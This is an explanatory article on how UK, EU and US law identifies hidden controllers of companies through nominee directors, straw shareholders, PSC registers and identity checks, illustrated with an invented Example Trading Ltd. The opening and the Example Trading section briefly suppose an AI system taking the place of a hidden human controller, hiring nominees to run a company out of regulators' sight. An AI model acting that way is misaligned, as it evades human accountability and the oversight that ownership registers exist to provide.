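# Shadow directors, nominee owners and straw men: how law identifies hidden control of companies, and whether it could identify an AI system

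## How a company can be run by someone whose name appears nowhere

Anyone can look up a British company and find the names of its directors and shareholders. But a company can also have a hidden controller, someone who decides what it does without appearing in its public records. That person can pay someone else to be the director, arrange for other people to hold the shares, and run the business by email.

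Many hidden controllers break no law, but others run companies after a court has banned them from doing so, or move money for a person whose assets a government has frozen. Judges, registrars and sanctions authorities have therefore developed ways to identify the person behind the names on paper, and they did so with human beings in mind. AI systems can now write the emails, approve the invoices and choose the suppliers, which is most of the work of running a small trading company. Whether the same methods would identify a software controller is a newer question, and understanding it requires knowing the older law.

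### A company is a separate person

In law, a company is a person that can own property, owe debts and sue in its own name. People in Britain have been able to create companies by registration since the Joint Stock Companies Act 1844 (Mortimore, *Historical Introduction to the Law Relating to the Duties and Liabilities of Directors*). Limited liability, which caps shareholders' losses at what they agreed to pay for their shares, followed in 1855.

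The leading case on companies' separate legal personality is *Salomon v Salomon & Co*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1896. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, had sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 shares. His wife and five children lent their names by holding one share each, because the statute then required seven members. When the company failed, its liquidator argued that it was only Salomon under another name. The Lords disagreed. They settled that a company is a separate person from its shareholders, and they found nothing in the statute that required the other six to have a substantial stake.

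In January 1916, a member of Parliament complained that foreigners, who could not own a British ship themselves, could own one through a company (Hansard, 1916, the record of parliamentary debates). Before the war, he said, two Germans could have registered a company, "say Hans and Fritz, Limited", and the company could have owned the ship.

A company has no body, so it needs human beings to act for it, and its directors do that. Under the standard constitution for British companies, which Mortimore traces to a model attached to the Companies Act 1862, the directors manage the business and can use all the company's powers except those that the statute or the constitution reserves to the shareholders. They decide together, at a meeting or by written resolution, though a private company may have a single director, who decides alone. A person the company has formally appointed is a de jure director.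 Since 1908 the Companies Acts have also counted as a director anyone "occupying the position of director, by whatever name called". This includes a de facto director, who does the job without a valid appointment.

Shareholders have power over the board, though they don't own the company's property and have no say in its daily business. They can give the directors binding instructions by special resolution, which takes three quarters of the votes. Since 1948 they have also been able to dismiss a director by ordinary resolution, which takes a bare majority. A person who can tell the holders of just over half the votes how to cast them can therefore dismiss any director who stops taking orders.

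Outsiders have little reason to look into any of this. Mortimore describes a rule, now in section 40 of the Companies Act 2006, that protects people who deal with a company in good faith. They may treat the directors' power to bind the company as free of any limit in its constitution, and they need not check for one. A supplier whose contract is signed by the appointed director will normally have a valid contract, even if someone else told the director to sign.

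### Legal title and benefit

Control over votes can be hidden because English law lets two people have different rights in the same share. The company lists the legal owner on its register of members, sends him the notices and dividends, and counts his vote. The beneficial owner has the right to the money and to decide what the legal owner does with the share.

The usual way to separate registered ownership of shares from the benefit of owning them is a declaration of trust, a document in which the registered holder states that he holds the shares for someone else. He generally also promises to hand over the dividends, vote as that person directs, and transfer the shares on request. That person can enforce these promises in court. The company need not know that the document exists. Section 126 of the Companies Act 2006 forbids companies registered in England and Wales to record notice of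 a trust on the register of members, so that a company can deal with the registered holder and leave disputes about who is entitled to the benefit to others.

In trust law, a "beneficial owner" is whoever has the benefit of the property, which can be another company, but in anti-money-laundering law it is always a human being. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, uses the anti-money-laundering meaning in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), where the legal owner is the shareholder in the commercial registry and the beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns, controls and benefits from the company.

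In 1935, after the collapse of the firm James and Shakespeare, a member of Parliament asked for share registers to name beneficial owners beside their nominees. Hansard for February 1935 reports that the minister noted the suggestion for investigation. The idea came up again in 1947. According to Hansard for July of that year, the Guaranty Trust Company of New York appeared as the owner of 500,000 shares in the engineering company Vickers, and a member asked how anyone could find out whether it really owned them. Sir Stafford Cripps answered for the government that any line between beneficial and other holdings would have to be "purely artificial" where people held shares through banks.

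### Nominees, straw men, shells and fronts

A nominee is anyone who holds an office or a share for somebody else. A nominee director sits on the board for another person, whose identity may or may not be public. A nominee shareholder is the registered holder of shares that in substance belong to someone else. The term "nominee" does not imply dishonesty. A straw man is a nominee who lends a name to conceal the real owner or controller. American sanctions papers use the term "straw owner".

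A shell company has little or no staff or trade, and may exist only to hold a building or a bank account. A front company is one whose visible business or owners conceal whom it serves. It can be busy and profitable, as a restaurant that sells real dinners might be. A dormant company that its founder owns openly is a shell but not a front.

*Duties owed by shadow directors* (Witney, 2016) describes a 2013 British government paper that used "nominee directors" for people who join a board so that someone else can use the company for crime. By April 2014 the government preferred "front directors", a sensible change because "nominee directors" also covers many respectable people.

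The most common lawful use of nominees is to hold listed shares. An investor who buys through a broker seldom appears on the share register. The register instead lists a nominee company that holds shares for thousands of customers, so when one customer sells to another, only the broker's own books need to change. In the United States, a single nominee, Cede & Co., is the registered holder of most listed shares. Joint ventures use nominee directors. Two businesses that set up a third each appoint people to its board, and everyone involved knows which business each director represents. Witney also mentions nominees in corporate groups and private equity. Nominees can also keep a buyer's identity private. In the 1960s, the Disney company bought more than 27,000 acres in Florida through companies with unrelated names so that landowners would not raise their prices.

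Unlawful arrangements can use the same paperwork as lawful ones. *Directors' duties* (2018), by the law firm Walker Morris, describes the traditional image of the hidden director as a man of dubious commercial reputation, often one who could not serve openly because a court had disqualified him. The government paper that Witney describes drew on reports by the World Bank and the campaign group Global Witness about nominee directors in tax evasion and money laundering. Such arrangements are unlawful because of their purpose, or because someone gives a false answer to a registrar or a bank. An honest investor might sign the same declaration of trust, so finding one does not show an investigator that the arrangement is unlawful.

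### "Accustomed to act"

The First World War made hidden control of companies a public grievance, and British law still uses words that Parliament chose then. In *Daimler Company, Limited v. Continental Tyre and Rubber Company (Great Britain), Limited* (1916), the House of Lords considered an English company that sold German tyres. A German company held 23,398 of its 25,000 shares. German subjects held the rest, except for one share held by the secretary, who was born in Germany but had become a British subject. All the directors were German. When the company sued Daimler for about £5,600 owed for goods, Daimler argued that paying would be trading with the enemy. The Court of Appeal, with one judge dissenting, held that the company was a separate entity and remained English regardless of who owned it.

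The Lords reversed that decision because nobody with authority had started the action. They split on the larger question of whether the company was an enemy. Lord Halsbury thought it was, comparing it to a bag of English manufacture with the enemy's gold inside. Lord Shaw and Lord Parmoor thought it was an English company and not an enemy. Lord Parker, with three others agreeing, tentatively concluded that the character of its shareholders could not by itself make a company an enemy, but that it would become one if the people "de facto in control of its affairs" were "taking instructions from" enemies.

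Meanwhile, Parliament was working on disclosure. A 1916 law on business names required anyone trading under a name other than their own to register their identity and nationality. According to Hansard, a minister told the Commons that October that the law's principle was "that a person who trades should disclose who he is". It excluded companies because they already had a register. Hansard also records that in February 1917 a Major Hunt asked for a supplementary bill to cover companies that had "escaped through the loophole" and whose shareholders, directors and managers might be German. The Companies (Particulars as to Directors) Act 1917 followed.

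The Act required fuller particulars of directors, and an obvious way round it was to appoint British directors and go on giving them orders. At second reading, Sir John Rutherford said that a company's British directors might be "merely the nominees of a debenture holder", a lender to the company, who might be an alien. The Solicitor-General, Sir Gordon Hewart, answered that the clause covered a lender only if the directors were accustomed to follow his instructions (Hansard, 8 June 1917). The clause, as printed in Hansard for 22 June, extended the word "director" to "any person in accordance with whose directions or instructions" a company's directors "are accustomed to act". Hansard also shows that Hewart had the duty of disclosure extended to companies incorporated abroad, in case people registered in Guernsey to escape it.

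The Act was meant to expose foreign, and above all German, influence behind a British name or a British board. This is plain from the official form, which The Edinburgh Gazette published that August in *The Companies (Particulars as to Directors) Act, 1917* (1917). The form has columns for present and former names, nationality, "nationality of origin", residence and occupation, and a footnote repeats the extended definition of a director. The Act worked imperfectly even against directors who held office openly. Sigmund Dornberger, the German-born governing director of a company called Thornhill, Limited, had changed his own name to Thornhill in October 1915. His particulars reached the register in 1918, but a minister conceded in Hansard for May 1919 that only companies registered after 22 November 1916 had to print such details on their letters and catalogues. Thornhill, Limited was older,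 so it did not have to show its customers his former name or nationality.

The war was only part of the reason for the Act. Bills to make traders disclose their names had come before Parliament since 1900, mainly to protect suppliers who gave credit to people they could not identify. Hansard records that when a member in 1927 called the rules on publishing directors' names "War-time restrictions", the President of the Board of Trade replied that chambers of commerce had pressed for the business-names law for many years before 1914, and that the 1917 Act was its "essential corollary".

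The 1917 definition applied only to the sections about returns and registers, so it put people's names on record without making them liable for what the company did. The Companies Act 1980 introduced the label "shadow director", according to the accountants HW Fisher in *No more power without responsibility* (2016). Section 251 of the *Companies Act 2006* uses almost the same wording as the 1917 definition, but the wording now helps to determine who has a director's duties and liabilities.

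### Why one test will not do

Rutherford's lender could dictate to a board without owning any shares, while an investor may own every share in a company and never give it an instruction. Whether owning the shares or giving the instructions matters depends on why one wants to know who is behind the company.

In company law, judges decide who is responsible for what the company did. They look at who gave the orders and whether the board habitually obeyed, because it would be unfair to impose a director's duties on someone merely for putting money into the company. The evidence becomes available after the events, often when the company has failed and a liquidator has its correspondence.

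Laws on company registers must define who has to be disclosed. Huge numbers of companies, nearly all of them honest, have to apply the definition themselves without a trial, so legislators use percentages of shares and votes, backed up by a looser test of influence. The disclosures are meant to name a human being.

Sanctions authorities want to know who owns a company because they aim to stop sanctioned people from using their wealth, and a bank may have to decide within hours whether to freeze an account. Ownership therefore counts even if the owner has been entirely passive, and in Britain and the European Union control can count without ownership. The same person can be a company's owner for one legal purpose and have no legal connection to it for another, and both findings can be correct.

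### Example Trading Ltd

Each of these tests can be applied to an invented company, Example Trading Ltd. It is a British private company with one director, a nominee who takes a fee and signs what arrives by email. Three of its four shareholders hold 24% each and the fourth holds 28%. All four are nominees, and each has signed a private declaration of trust in favour of the same person, H.

H is the beneficial owner of the whole company and can direct every vote in it. The public sees a real director, whose signature is genuine, and four minority shareholders with no visible connection to one another, only one of whom holds more than a quarter of the shares. A liquidator trying to hold H responsible for the company's conduct would want the emails. A sanctions officer trying to establish who owns the company would want the four declarations of trust and, if they were found, would not need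 the emails.

For now, H is a human being with a passport, a bank account and something to lose. Later, an AI system will take H's place. Knobel has suggested that an AI agent could remotely hire a nominee to form a company in person on its behalf, so a human being would still be involved, "even if only nominally".

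## What registers of owners and controllers record and check

An inquiry into who is behind a company usually starts with a free search at Companies House, the agency that registers British companies. The search shows the directors, any shareholder lists the company has filed and, since April 2016, its people with significant control, or PSCs. Until 17 November 2025, most companies also had to keep their own PSC register, according to the government's guide *Register of people with significant control*. Companies House now holds the register for all of them.

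The information comes from the company, which must investigate who its PSCs are and report them. A false filing is a criminal offence. But if a company has a hidden controller, the person filling in the form may well be the controller's nominee.

### The five conditions

Schedule 1A to the *Companies Act 2006* has five conditions, and an individual who meets any one of them is a PSC. ("Individual" means a human being, so a company could not enter an AI system as its PSC.) The conditions are:

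1. The person holds more than 25% of the company's shares, directly or indirectly.
2. The person holds more than 25% of the voting rights, directly or indirectly.
3. The person has a direct or indirect right to appoint or remove most of the board.
4. The person has the right to exercise, or actually exercises, "significant influence or control" over the company.
5. The person has that kind of influence or control over a trust, or over a partnership that is not a legal person, and the trustees or partners would themselves meet one of the other conditions.

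Shares and votes have separate conditions because one person can have many of one and few of the other. The Schedule measures a shareholding by nominal value, the fixed face value of each share. Suppose a company has issued 900 non-voting shares and 100 voting shares, all with a face value of £1. Whoever holds the 100 voting shares has a tenth of the share capital and all the votes. The condition about the board also depends on votes rather than the number of directors. If one director has four votes at board meetings and three others have one each, the right to appoint the director with four votes meets the condition.

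To hold shares "indirectly", a person must have a majority stake in the company that holds them. This usually means most of its votes, though "dominant influence" over it also counts. The rule is all or nothing, so someone with 51% of company A, which holds 30% of company B, counts as holding the whole 30%, despite being entitled to only about 15% of B's profits. Someone with 40% of A, where A owns all of B, is entitled to about 40% of B's profits but holds none of its shares indirectly, unless that person dominates A in some other way.

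If company A owns company B, and A is a British company with its own entry on the register, B generally names only A as its owner. A searcher then has to open A's entry to find out who owns A. A British company owned through a foreign company should instead name the person who ultimately controls it. In *50000 UK companies fail to declare their beneficial owner*, the tax think tank Tax Policy Associates gives the example of an oligarch whose British company belongs to a Panamanian company, which belongs to his personal chef. Before 2016, a search would have ended at the Panamanian company. The British company should now name the oligarch, and neither the Panamanian company nor the chef.

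The condition about significant influence or control can apply to someone with no shares and no formal rights. The government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of "significant influence or control" over companies* (2026) treats the ability to direct a company's activities as a sign of control, and the ability to ensure that the company generally does what one wants as a sign of significant influence. The person does not have to profit.

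A person who has the right to exercise significant influence or control over a company can be a PSC even if they never use that right. Someone who can settle the business plan or choose the chief executive without consulting anyone is likely to be a PSC, and so is someone who can veto the business plan. But the guidance treats a small investor's vetoes over matters such as winding up the company as ordinary protection rather than control.

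A person's conduct alone can also make them a PSC. The guidance gives two examples, a person outside the board who regularly directs or influences "a significant section of the board" and a founder who has sold most of his shares but whose advice on how to vote is almost always followed by the majority shareholders. Every shadow director is a PSC on this basis, and so are some people who are not shadow directors.

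The guidance also lists roles that do not by themselves make someone a PSC, including lawyers, accountants, suppliers, customers, lenders, liquidators and the company's own directors. The lender Sir John Rutherford described in the 1917 debates, who dictated to a board of British nominees, would therefore be exempt unless his role differed materially from what is generally understood as a lender's. Giving orders to the whole board would surely be such a difference. A "consultant" who in practice makes the decisions would lose the exemption in the same way. An investigator who finds such a person on the payroll needs to know what he did, but the register does not record that.

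The condition about trusts and partnerships works similarly. It covers, for example, a person who has put shares into a trust but still gives the trustees instructions that they generally follow.

### What Example Trading Ltd should file

If these conditions applied only to registered holders, a hidden controller who used nominees would escape most of them. The Schedule therefore treats a share held by a nominee as belonging to the person the nominee holds it for, and not to the nominee. Similarly, if an arrangement lets a right be exercised only on someone's instructions or with their consent, that person counts as holding the right. Even an understanding that no court would enforce can count as an arrangement if it has some stability.

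In Example Trading Ltd, four nominees hold 24%, 24%, 24% and 28% of the shares, all for H. The register records shares and votes in bands, so an honest filing would list H as the only PSC, with 75% or more of the shares, 75% or more of the votes, and the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board. H's emails to the director would also amount to significant influence or control, but the company need not report that because H already meets one of the conditions about shares, votes or the board. The nominees would not be listed as PSCs, and neither would the director, because sole director is an exempt role.

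The false filing omits H and names the nominee with 28% as the PSC, recording their holding as between 25% and 50% of the shares and votes. The other three shareholders are below the threshold, and nothing in the entry looks unusual.

A careful reader might notice that nobody seems to be in charge, since the director has no shares and no shareholder alone has enough votes to dismiss him. That is a reason to look further into who decides what the company does, but it is not evidence of a front. The same would be true if four friends had invested in a café and hired a manager.

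Tax Policy Associates reports that some people have their companies falsely name someone else, often an employee, as the person with significant control (PSC), and that other companies name nobody.

### When no one qualifies

Some companies have no PSC and may file a statement that they have no registrable person. For example, if five unrelated people each own a fifth of a company, vote independently and leave its directors to run the business, nobody meets any of the conditions.

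The register alone does not show whether this statement is true. If H's nominees had each held exactly 25%, none would have held *more than* 25%, and the company could have filed the statement without naming any of them as a PSC. The statement would have been false, because all the shares count as H's, but on the public record it would look the same as the one the five investors filed truthfully. Knobel argues that authorities should treat companies that claim to have no beneficial owner as high risk and identify all their shareholders. That seems right for companies where something else is odd, but a rule for every such company would also cover many clubs, residents' associations and businesses with several equal partners.

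Most other countries fill the gap with a manager's name. They follow the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering. Its method for identifying a company's beneficial owner has three steps, often called a cascade. A bank, for example, first looks for the human beings who ultimately have a controlling ownership interest. If there are none, or if the bank doubts that the apparent owners are the real ones, it looks for anyone who exercises control by other means. If it still finds nobody, it identifies the human being who is the senior managing official, such as the chief executive.

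The bank would identify H at the first step if it were given honest answers. If the answers were false, it would identify the nominee with 28%, and would ask who else might be in control only if it had doubts. If the nominees held 25% each and the bank suspected nothing, it would reach the last step and record the name of the director, who is also a nominee.

*Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* (Jofre and Knobel, 2025) reports that the UK has no such fallback for its register. Jofre works for Open Ownership, a group that promotes ownership registers, and Knobel works for the Tax Justice Network. The fallback ensures that there is always a person to question, but it can put a manager who owns nothing into a database of owners, where a hurried reader may mistake him for one. The British register instead shows a blank, and an investigator can count how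 many there are.

### A million companies with no owner on record

Jofre and Knobel did count them, using the PSC data as it stood on 7 June 2024, which Open Ownership had converted to a standard format and matched with other company records. They removed dissolved companies and relationships that had ended, and merged duplicate records of the same person or company. This left about 6.1 million companies and other legal entities and 5.2 million individual owners. They then looked at what an ordinary entry contains to identify unusual ones.

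Ordinary entries are simple. Of the individual owners, 88% were linked to only one entity. Of the declarations of shares or votes, 56% were in the top band, from 75% to 100%, which suggests that many British companies have one owner who controls everything.

The study found 1,201,176 entities, about a fifth of the total, with no individual owner on record. Of these, 86,468 named only other companies as their owners, and the remaining 1,114,708 had no ownership record at all. Jofre and Knobel could not tell how many of these had broken the law, how many had lawfully reported that nobody qualified, and how many appeared because of errors in the data, so the figure is not a count of hidden controllers.

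Other entries may name the wrong person. In total, 644,405 people were PSCs of more than one entity, most of them of just two. The person with the most was the registered owner of 1,296 entities, and earlier investigations had linked that person to a formation agent that sells ready-made "shelf" companies, which may sit dormant until a customer buys them. The next four people had 1,064, 810, 665 and 654. Jofre and Knobel think that anyone with more than 20 entities is likely to be a senior manager or a nominee, and they say that the data alone does not suggest wrongdoing.

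Jofre and Knobel also found that one company had been able to file entries for 41 PSCs, each of whom had declared between 25% and 50% of the votes. Totals above 100% can be correct, because the Schedule treats each joint holder of a share as holding all of it, but they considered this entry plainly inaccurate.

An analysis like this finds only entries that look unusual. Example Trading's false filing would resemble about 1.2 million others in which someone with several kinds of interest in one company declared between 25% and 50% of both the shares and the votes. Many of those people probably own half of a company with a partner who owns the other half. A company with a single PSC in that band is less typical, and an analyst could list the companies whose declared PSCs do not account for a majority of the votes. The list would include H's company, but also any family firm in which an uncle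 holds 28% and the cousins hold the rest.

The Tax Justice Network proposes abolishing the threshold and requiring companies to disclose everyone with at least one share, vote or benefit, as Argentina does. Critics object that registries and banks would have to identify and verify more people. The network replies that a company already has to trace all its owners to establish that none of them has more than 25%, and that most companies have only one or two. The change would add three names to Example Trading's false filing. H's name would still be missing, but an investigator could interview four people and compare their answers, and four nominees may find it harder than one to keep a false account consistent.

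The network also doubts that the condition about influence or control makes up for a high threshold, because outsiders can rarely assess influence without a company's internal documents. In the 2024 data, only 4.2% of declared interests were of that kind. Companies therefore seldom report the condition that best describes a hidden controller who acts through other people. Such control may be rare, or the people who have it may not declare it, and the register's data cannot show which.

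Knobel's more basic explanation for poor reporting is that nobody needs to be on the register of beneficial owners to vote, receive dividends or run a company, so only conscience and the fear of penalties make people file accurately. By contrast, people tell the land registry the truth about who legally owns a house because they want the law to protect their title, and a company wants outsiders to know who can sign for it. Knobel would make registration a condition of voting and receiving dividends. More radically, he would replace limited liability with a system in which owners answer for a company's obligations in proportion to their stakes, which would give creditors their own reasons to find out who the owners were. The first proposal would put pressure on H only if someone discovered that H existed, since the nominees could register themselves and collect the dividends as before.

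### Checking that people are who they say they are

When Jofre and Knobel collected their data, Companies House did not verify it. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has since introduced identity checks for directors and PSCs. Voluntary checks began on 8 April 2025, and more than a million people had completed one by early November, according to Companies House (2025). The checks became compulsory on 18 November 2025, with a 12-month transition for people already on the register.

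Most people can use the government's online service, GOV.UK One Login, by scanning a passport with an app. Others can go to a Post Office or pay an authorised firm to do the check. Each person who passes receives a personal code, which goes into the company's filings. Nobody can now form a company until its directors have verified their identities, and a new PSC has 14 days to do so. Existing directors had to give their codes with the company's next annual confirmation statement. Existing PSCs who were not directors had a 14-day window starting on the first day of their birth month.

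By the end of June 2026, 55% of directors and 42% of PSCs had confirmed their verified identities to Companies House. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026), written for Law Debenture, a firm that sells verification services, reports these figures from the agency. The percentages understate compliance because people whose deadlines fell later in the year were not yet late. A PSC born in October, for instance, might not have had to confirm anything until the autumn.

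Later figures are much higher, but they count companies and appointments rather than people. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reports that on 11 November 2026, six days before the transition ended, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statements, and another 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. A week later, Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) put compliance at around 90% of live companies, with more than 12 million verified appointments. Because one person can hold many appointments and companies are counted separately from people, these figures do not show how many PSCs were still unverified, and the rise from 42% to 90% does not measure the progress PSCs made between June and November.

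Companies House starts with reminders and moves on to penalties or prosecution. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced its first prosecutions in September. The scheme still has gaps. Where a company's registered owner is another company, an officer of the owner will have to pass a check, but only from a later date, according to *Companies House reform timing of compulsory ID verification confirmed* by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya. People who submit documents on companies' behalf will not need a check until November 2027 at the earliest, according to *Companies House* (2026) by the accountants' professional body ICAEW.

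Companies House says the checks have led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal details and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for PSCs. They also make it harder to register a company in the name of an invented director or with a stolen passport. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains that this was part of their purpose.

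Every identity check can be accurate and the register entry still false, because a nominee who uses his own name will pass. In Example Trading, the director and the nominee with 28% would both pass, since they are who they claim to be. The other three shareholders would not have to verify their identities, because the duty applies only to directors and PSCs. H would never receive a request, as H's name is in none of the filings.

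Before identity checks were introduced, a name on the register might have belonged to nobody, or to someone who had never heard of the company. A verified name almost always belongs to a real person who has shown a passport or similar document, and an investigator can ask that person who pays him and who sends the emails. But a bank clerk who sees the word "verified" could trust the ownership entry too much, because nobody has tested the claim that this person, and no one else, has significant control.

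### Who may look in the European Union

Anyone can read the British register, but registers in the EU are no longer open to everyone. A 2015 directive gave access to people who could show a legitimate interest, and in 2018 the EU opened the registers to the general public. On 22 November 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down the 2018 change after a challenge from Luxembourg based on the right to privacy. Maíra Martini of the campaign group Transparency International argued that the more people can see the data, the more likely someone is to "connect the dots" (Pearson, 2022, *EU Court of Justice delivers blow to beneficial ownership transparency*).

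In May 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the *mandato fiduciario*, an Italian arrangement in which a trust company manages property for a client without necessarily owning it. Several trust companies had objected to disclosing who their clients were. According to the Court's summary, *Anti-money laundering* (2026), Italy may apply the disclosure rules for trusts to these arrangements, and giving the information to members of the public who show a legitimate interest is compatible with the right to privacy.

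In September 2026 the Court ruled on lists of shareholders, which in some countries had been public for decades. Seventeen minority shareholders of a Latvian company had challenged a law that put every shareholder's name, identity number, contact address and holding online, where anyone could download the data in bulk without giving their name. The Court found that this seriously interfered with privacy, because strangers could use the data to draw conclusions about a shareholder's wealth. It held that limiting access to people who show a legitimate interest would intrude less, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *EU law does not require the disclosure of information relating to all shareholders* (2026). To enforce sanctions, it suggested combining this limit with disclosure only of shareholders on a sanctions list.

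That suggestion would work for a sanctioned person who held shares openly, but not for one who used a nominee, because the nominee's name is on no list. Investigators want the other shareholders' names because some of them may be nominees. Knobel argues more broadly that to establish that someone is not a beneficial owner, an investigator has to know who holds all the other shares, including those split among several people to keep each holding below 25%. He also doubts that the legitimate-interest test works in practice. When Argentina's commercial registry applied such a test during a corruption investigation into a former vice president, journalists and legislators had to go to court to see the shareholder records.

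The Court acknowledged that checking who has a legitimate interest is difficult, but held that this does not justify opening the data to everyone. Its concern about bulk downloads by anonymous users is serious, because a blackmailer could use a list of wealthy people with their addresses. Knobel answers that several countries have published shareholder data for decades without evidence of misuse. He also concedes that most ownership registers do not work well, even where the public has full access, as in the UK. Public access lets more people spot a suspicious entry, but if the entry omits H's name, access alone does not reveal it.

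The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering package keeps the test of legitimate interest but presumes that journalists and campaign groups concerned with money laundering meet it. As adopted, its directive gave member states until 10 July 2026 to put the rules on access into national law, and until 10 July 2027 for most of the rest. A regulation in the package, which applies directly in every member state from 10 July 2027, lowers the ownership threshold from more than 25% to 25% or more, so four nominees with exactly a quarter each would all count as beneficial owners if they claimed to own their shares. The European Commission can reduce the threshold to 15% for riskier kinds of company. A company that cannot identify a beneficial owner will have to explain why and give details of its senior managers, which keeps the FATF's fallback without presenting a manager as an owner.

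### The American register

The United States created a register of companies' owners and controllers, then exempted almost all companies from it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021. It required each company to report anyone who owned or controlled at least 25% of it or exercised "substantial control" over it. The reports went to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, for use by law enforcement and certain others. The public never had access.

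The reporting rule took effect on 1 January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Courts blocked it for a time in late 2024 and early 2025. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American citizens and companies, then issued an interim rule exempting all companies formed in the United States. About 20,000 foreign companies were still covered.

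A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state still have to report, and they report only owners who are not US persons. FinCEN will delete the information it already holds about Americans. In the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent called reporting a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners and said that ending it would not compromise national security.

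On 27 October 2026, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), they argue that FinCEN had no authority to exempt 99.9% of the businesses that Congress meant to cover, and that the records may contain evidence of unsolved crimes. *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, by the law firm Sidley, notes that the exemption stays in force in the meantime. The Act itself stands, and Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear two cases against it. If the states win, domestic companies may have to report again.

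If Example Trading Ltd registered to do business in New York, it would have to report H to FinCEN, unless H was a US person. If H instead formed the same business in Delaware with the same nominees, the company would have nothing to report. A bank would then be the most likely place to find H's name, because American banks must still ask corporate customers about their beneficial owners when they open an account. But the nominee director would probably answer the bank's questions.

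## What nominee directors and shareholders owe, and to whom

An investigator who looks up Example Trading Ltd finds one director and four shareholders. All five do what H tells them, but only the director breaches a duty by obeying. The shareholders hold their shares on trust for H, so they owe H their loyalty, and shareholders can generally vote for any reason, including that someone told them to. The director owes his loyalty to the company, even if he has made a private promise to H.

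### The duty to decide for oneself

Section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires every director to "exercise independent judgment", with two exceptions. A director may follow an agreement that the company has duly entered into, and may act in any way that the company's constitution authorises. Joint venture partners can use these exceptions to agree openly how far their appointees may favour them. If Example Trading's director promises H in a letter to sign whatever arrives by email, neither exception applies, because the company is not a party to the letter.

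In a 2008 case, Mr Justice Warren said that a nominee director owes the same duties as any other director, and owes them to the company alone (reproduced on the legal blog Corporate Law and Governance, 2008). The company can expect the nominee's best independent judgment. Parties can qualify these duties only in the ways they could for any other director.

Judges developed these rules mostly in disputes about people everyone knew to be nominees. In *Scottish Co-operative Wholesale Society v Meyer*, the Society wanted to make rayon cloth after the Second World War and could get a licence only with the help of two experienced men, Dr Meyer and Mr Lucas. Together they formed a company in which the Society held most of the shares and appointed three of the five directors. Once the licensing rules ended, the Society no longer needed its partners. It moved into the same trade on its own and starved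 the joint company of supplies, while its three nominees did nothing.

In 1958 the House of Lords held that the Society had oppressed the two minority shareholders, and ordered it to buy their shares at the price they would have been worth without the oppression. Lord Denning said the nominees were wrong if they thought their first duty was to the Society. He treated their inaction as part of the oppression. But the order was against the Society, so the Lords did not have to decide whether the nominees were personally liable, or what they should have done once the two companies' interests conflicted.

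*Kuwait Asia Bank v National Mutual Life Nominees* concerned the liability of a shareholder that appoints directors. The bank was a large shareholder in a New Zealand company that took deposits from the public, and two of the bank's employees sat on the company's board. When the company failed, the trustee for the depositors sued both the directors and the bank, alleging negligence, according to lawreports.nz's *Kuwait Asia Bank EC v National Mutual Life Nominees Ltd* (1990). The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for some Commonwealth countries and British territories, held that the two men had to ignore the bank's wishes when they acted as directors, and could not use its instructions as an excuse. They were therefore not doing the bank's work when they sat on the board, so the bank was not liable for their carelessness.

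Under this reasoning, the more firmly judges insist that a nominee is independent, the more easily whoever appointed him can disclaim what he did. But the Privy Council case concerned directors who had allegedly been careless. The decision does not protect an appointor who actually gives the orders, whose liability depends on other rules.

According to Maitland Chambers' *In the matter of Neath Rugby Ltd v Neath-Swansea Ospreys Ltd* (2009), the Court of Appeal held in 2009 that being nominated as a director does not by itself create any duty to the nominator. The case involved two businessmen, Hawkes and Cuddy, who were partners in a company that owned Neath's rugby club. That company also owned half of the company behind the Ospreys, a new Welsh regional team, and appointed Cuddy as one of the team's two directors. Hawkes complained that Cuddy had failed to stand up for Neath on the Ospreys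 board, and the court rejected the complaint. A nominee may owe the nominator a duty because he is the nominator's employee or has made a separate agreement, but in the passage quoted by Corporate Law and Governance (2009), the court added that this cannot reduce what he owes the company. He may take the nominator's interests into account if he genuinely believes that his decision is best for the company. A nominee who has made incompatible promises may still have to break one of them.

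The same dispute had already exposed Michael Cuddy as a hidden director of Neath. He was an open nominee on the Ospreys board and had to think for himself there, but at Neath he made decisions for his wife, Simone. He had been a director of the club's previous owner, which had gone into liquidation, and insolvency law restricts former directors in that position from managing a new company with a similar name. Simone therefore sat on Neath's board and was the registered holder of his share. Maitland Chambers' *Frederick Geraint Hawkes v (1) Simone Francesca Cuddy (2) Michael Cuddy* (2007) describes her as his "cipher and mouthpiece". The judge declared, without waiting for a full trial, that Cuddy had performed a director's acts in her name and used her name to conceal that he was a de facto director.

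### The director who did what the letter said

*Central Bank of Ecuador v Conticorp* is closer to Example Trading than any of these cases. In 1995 the Ortega family, who controlled an Ecuadorian banking group, had a fund called IAMF set up in the Bahamas. It looked like an independent mutual fund, but all its money came from or through one of the family's banks, which had raised it from Ecuadorian depositors. IAMF's only director was Michael Taylor, a Bahamian accountant, who received 2,500 Bahamian dollars a year. In July 1995 one of the Ortega brothers wrote to him naming five people who could "give full instructions" about the fund. The instructions went from Ecuador to Ansbacher, a merchant bank that administered the fund, and then to Taylor.

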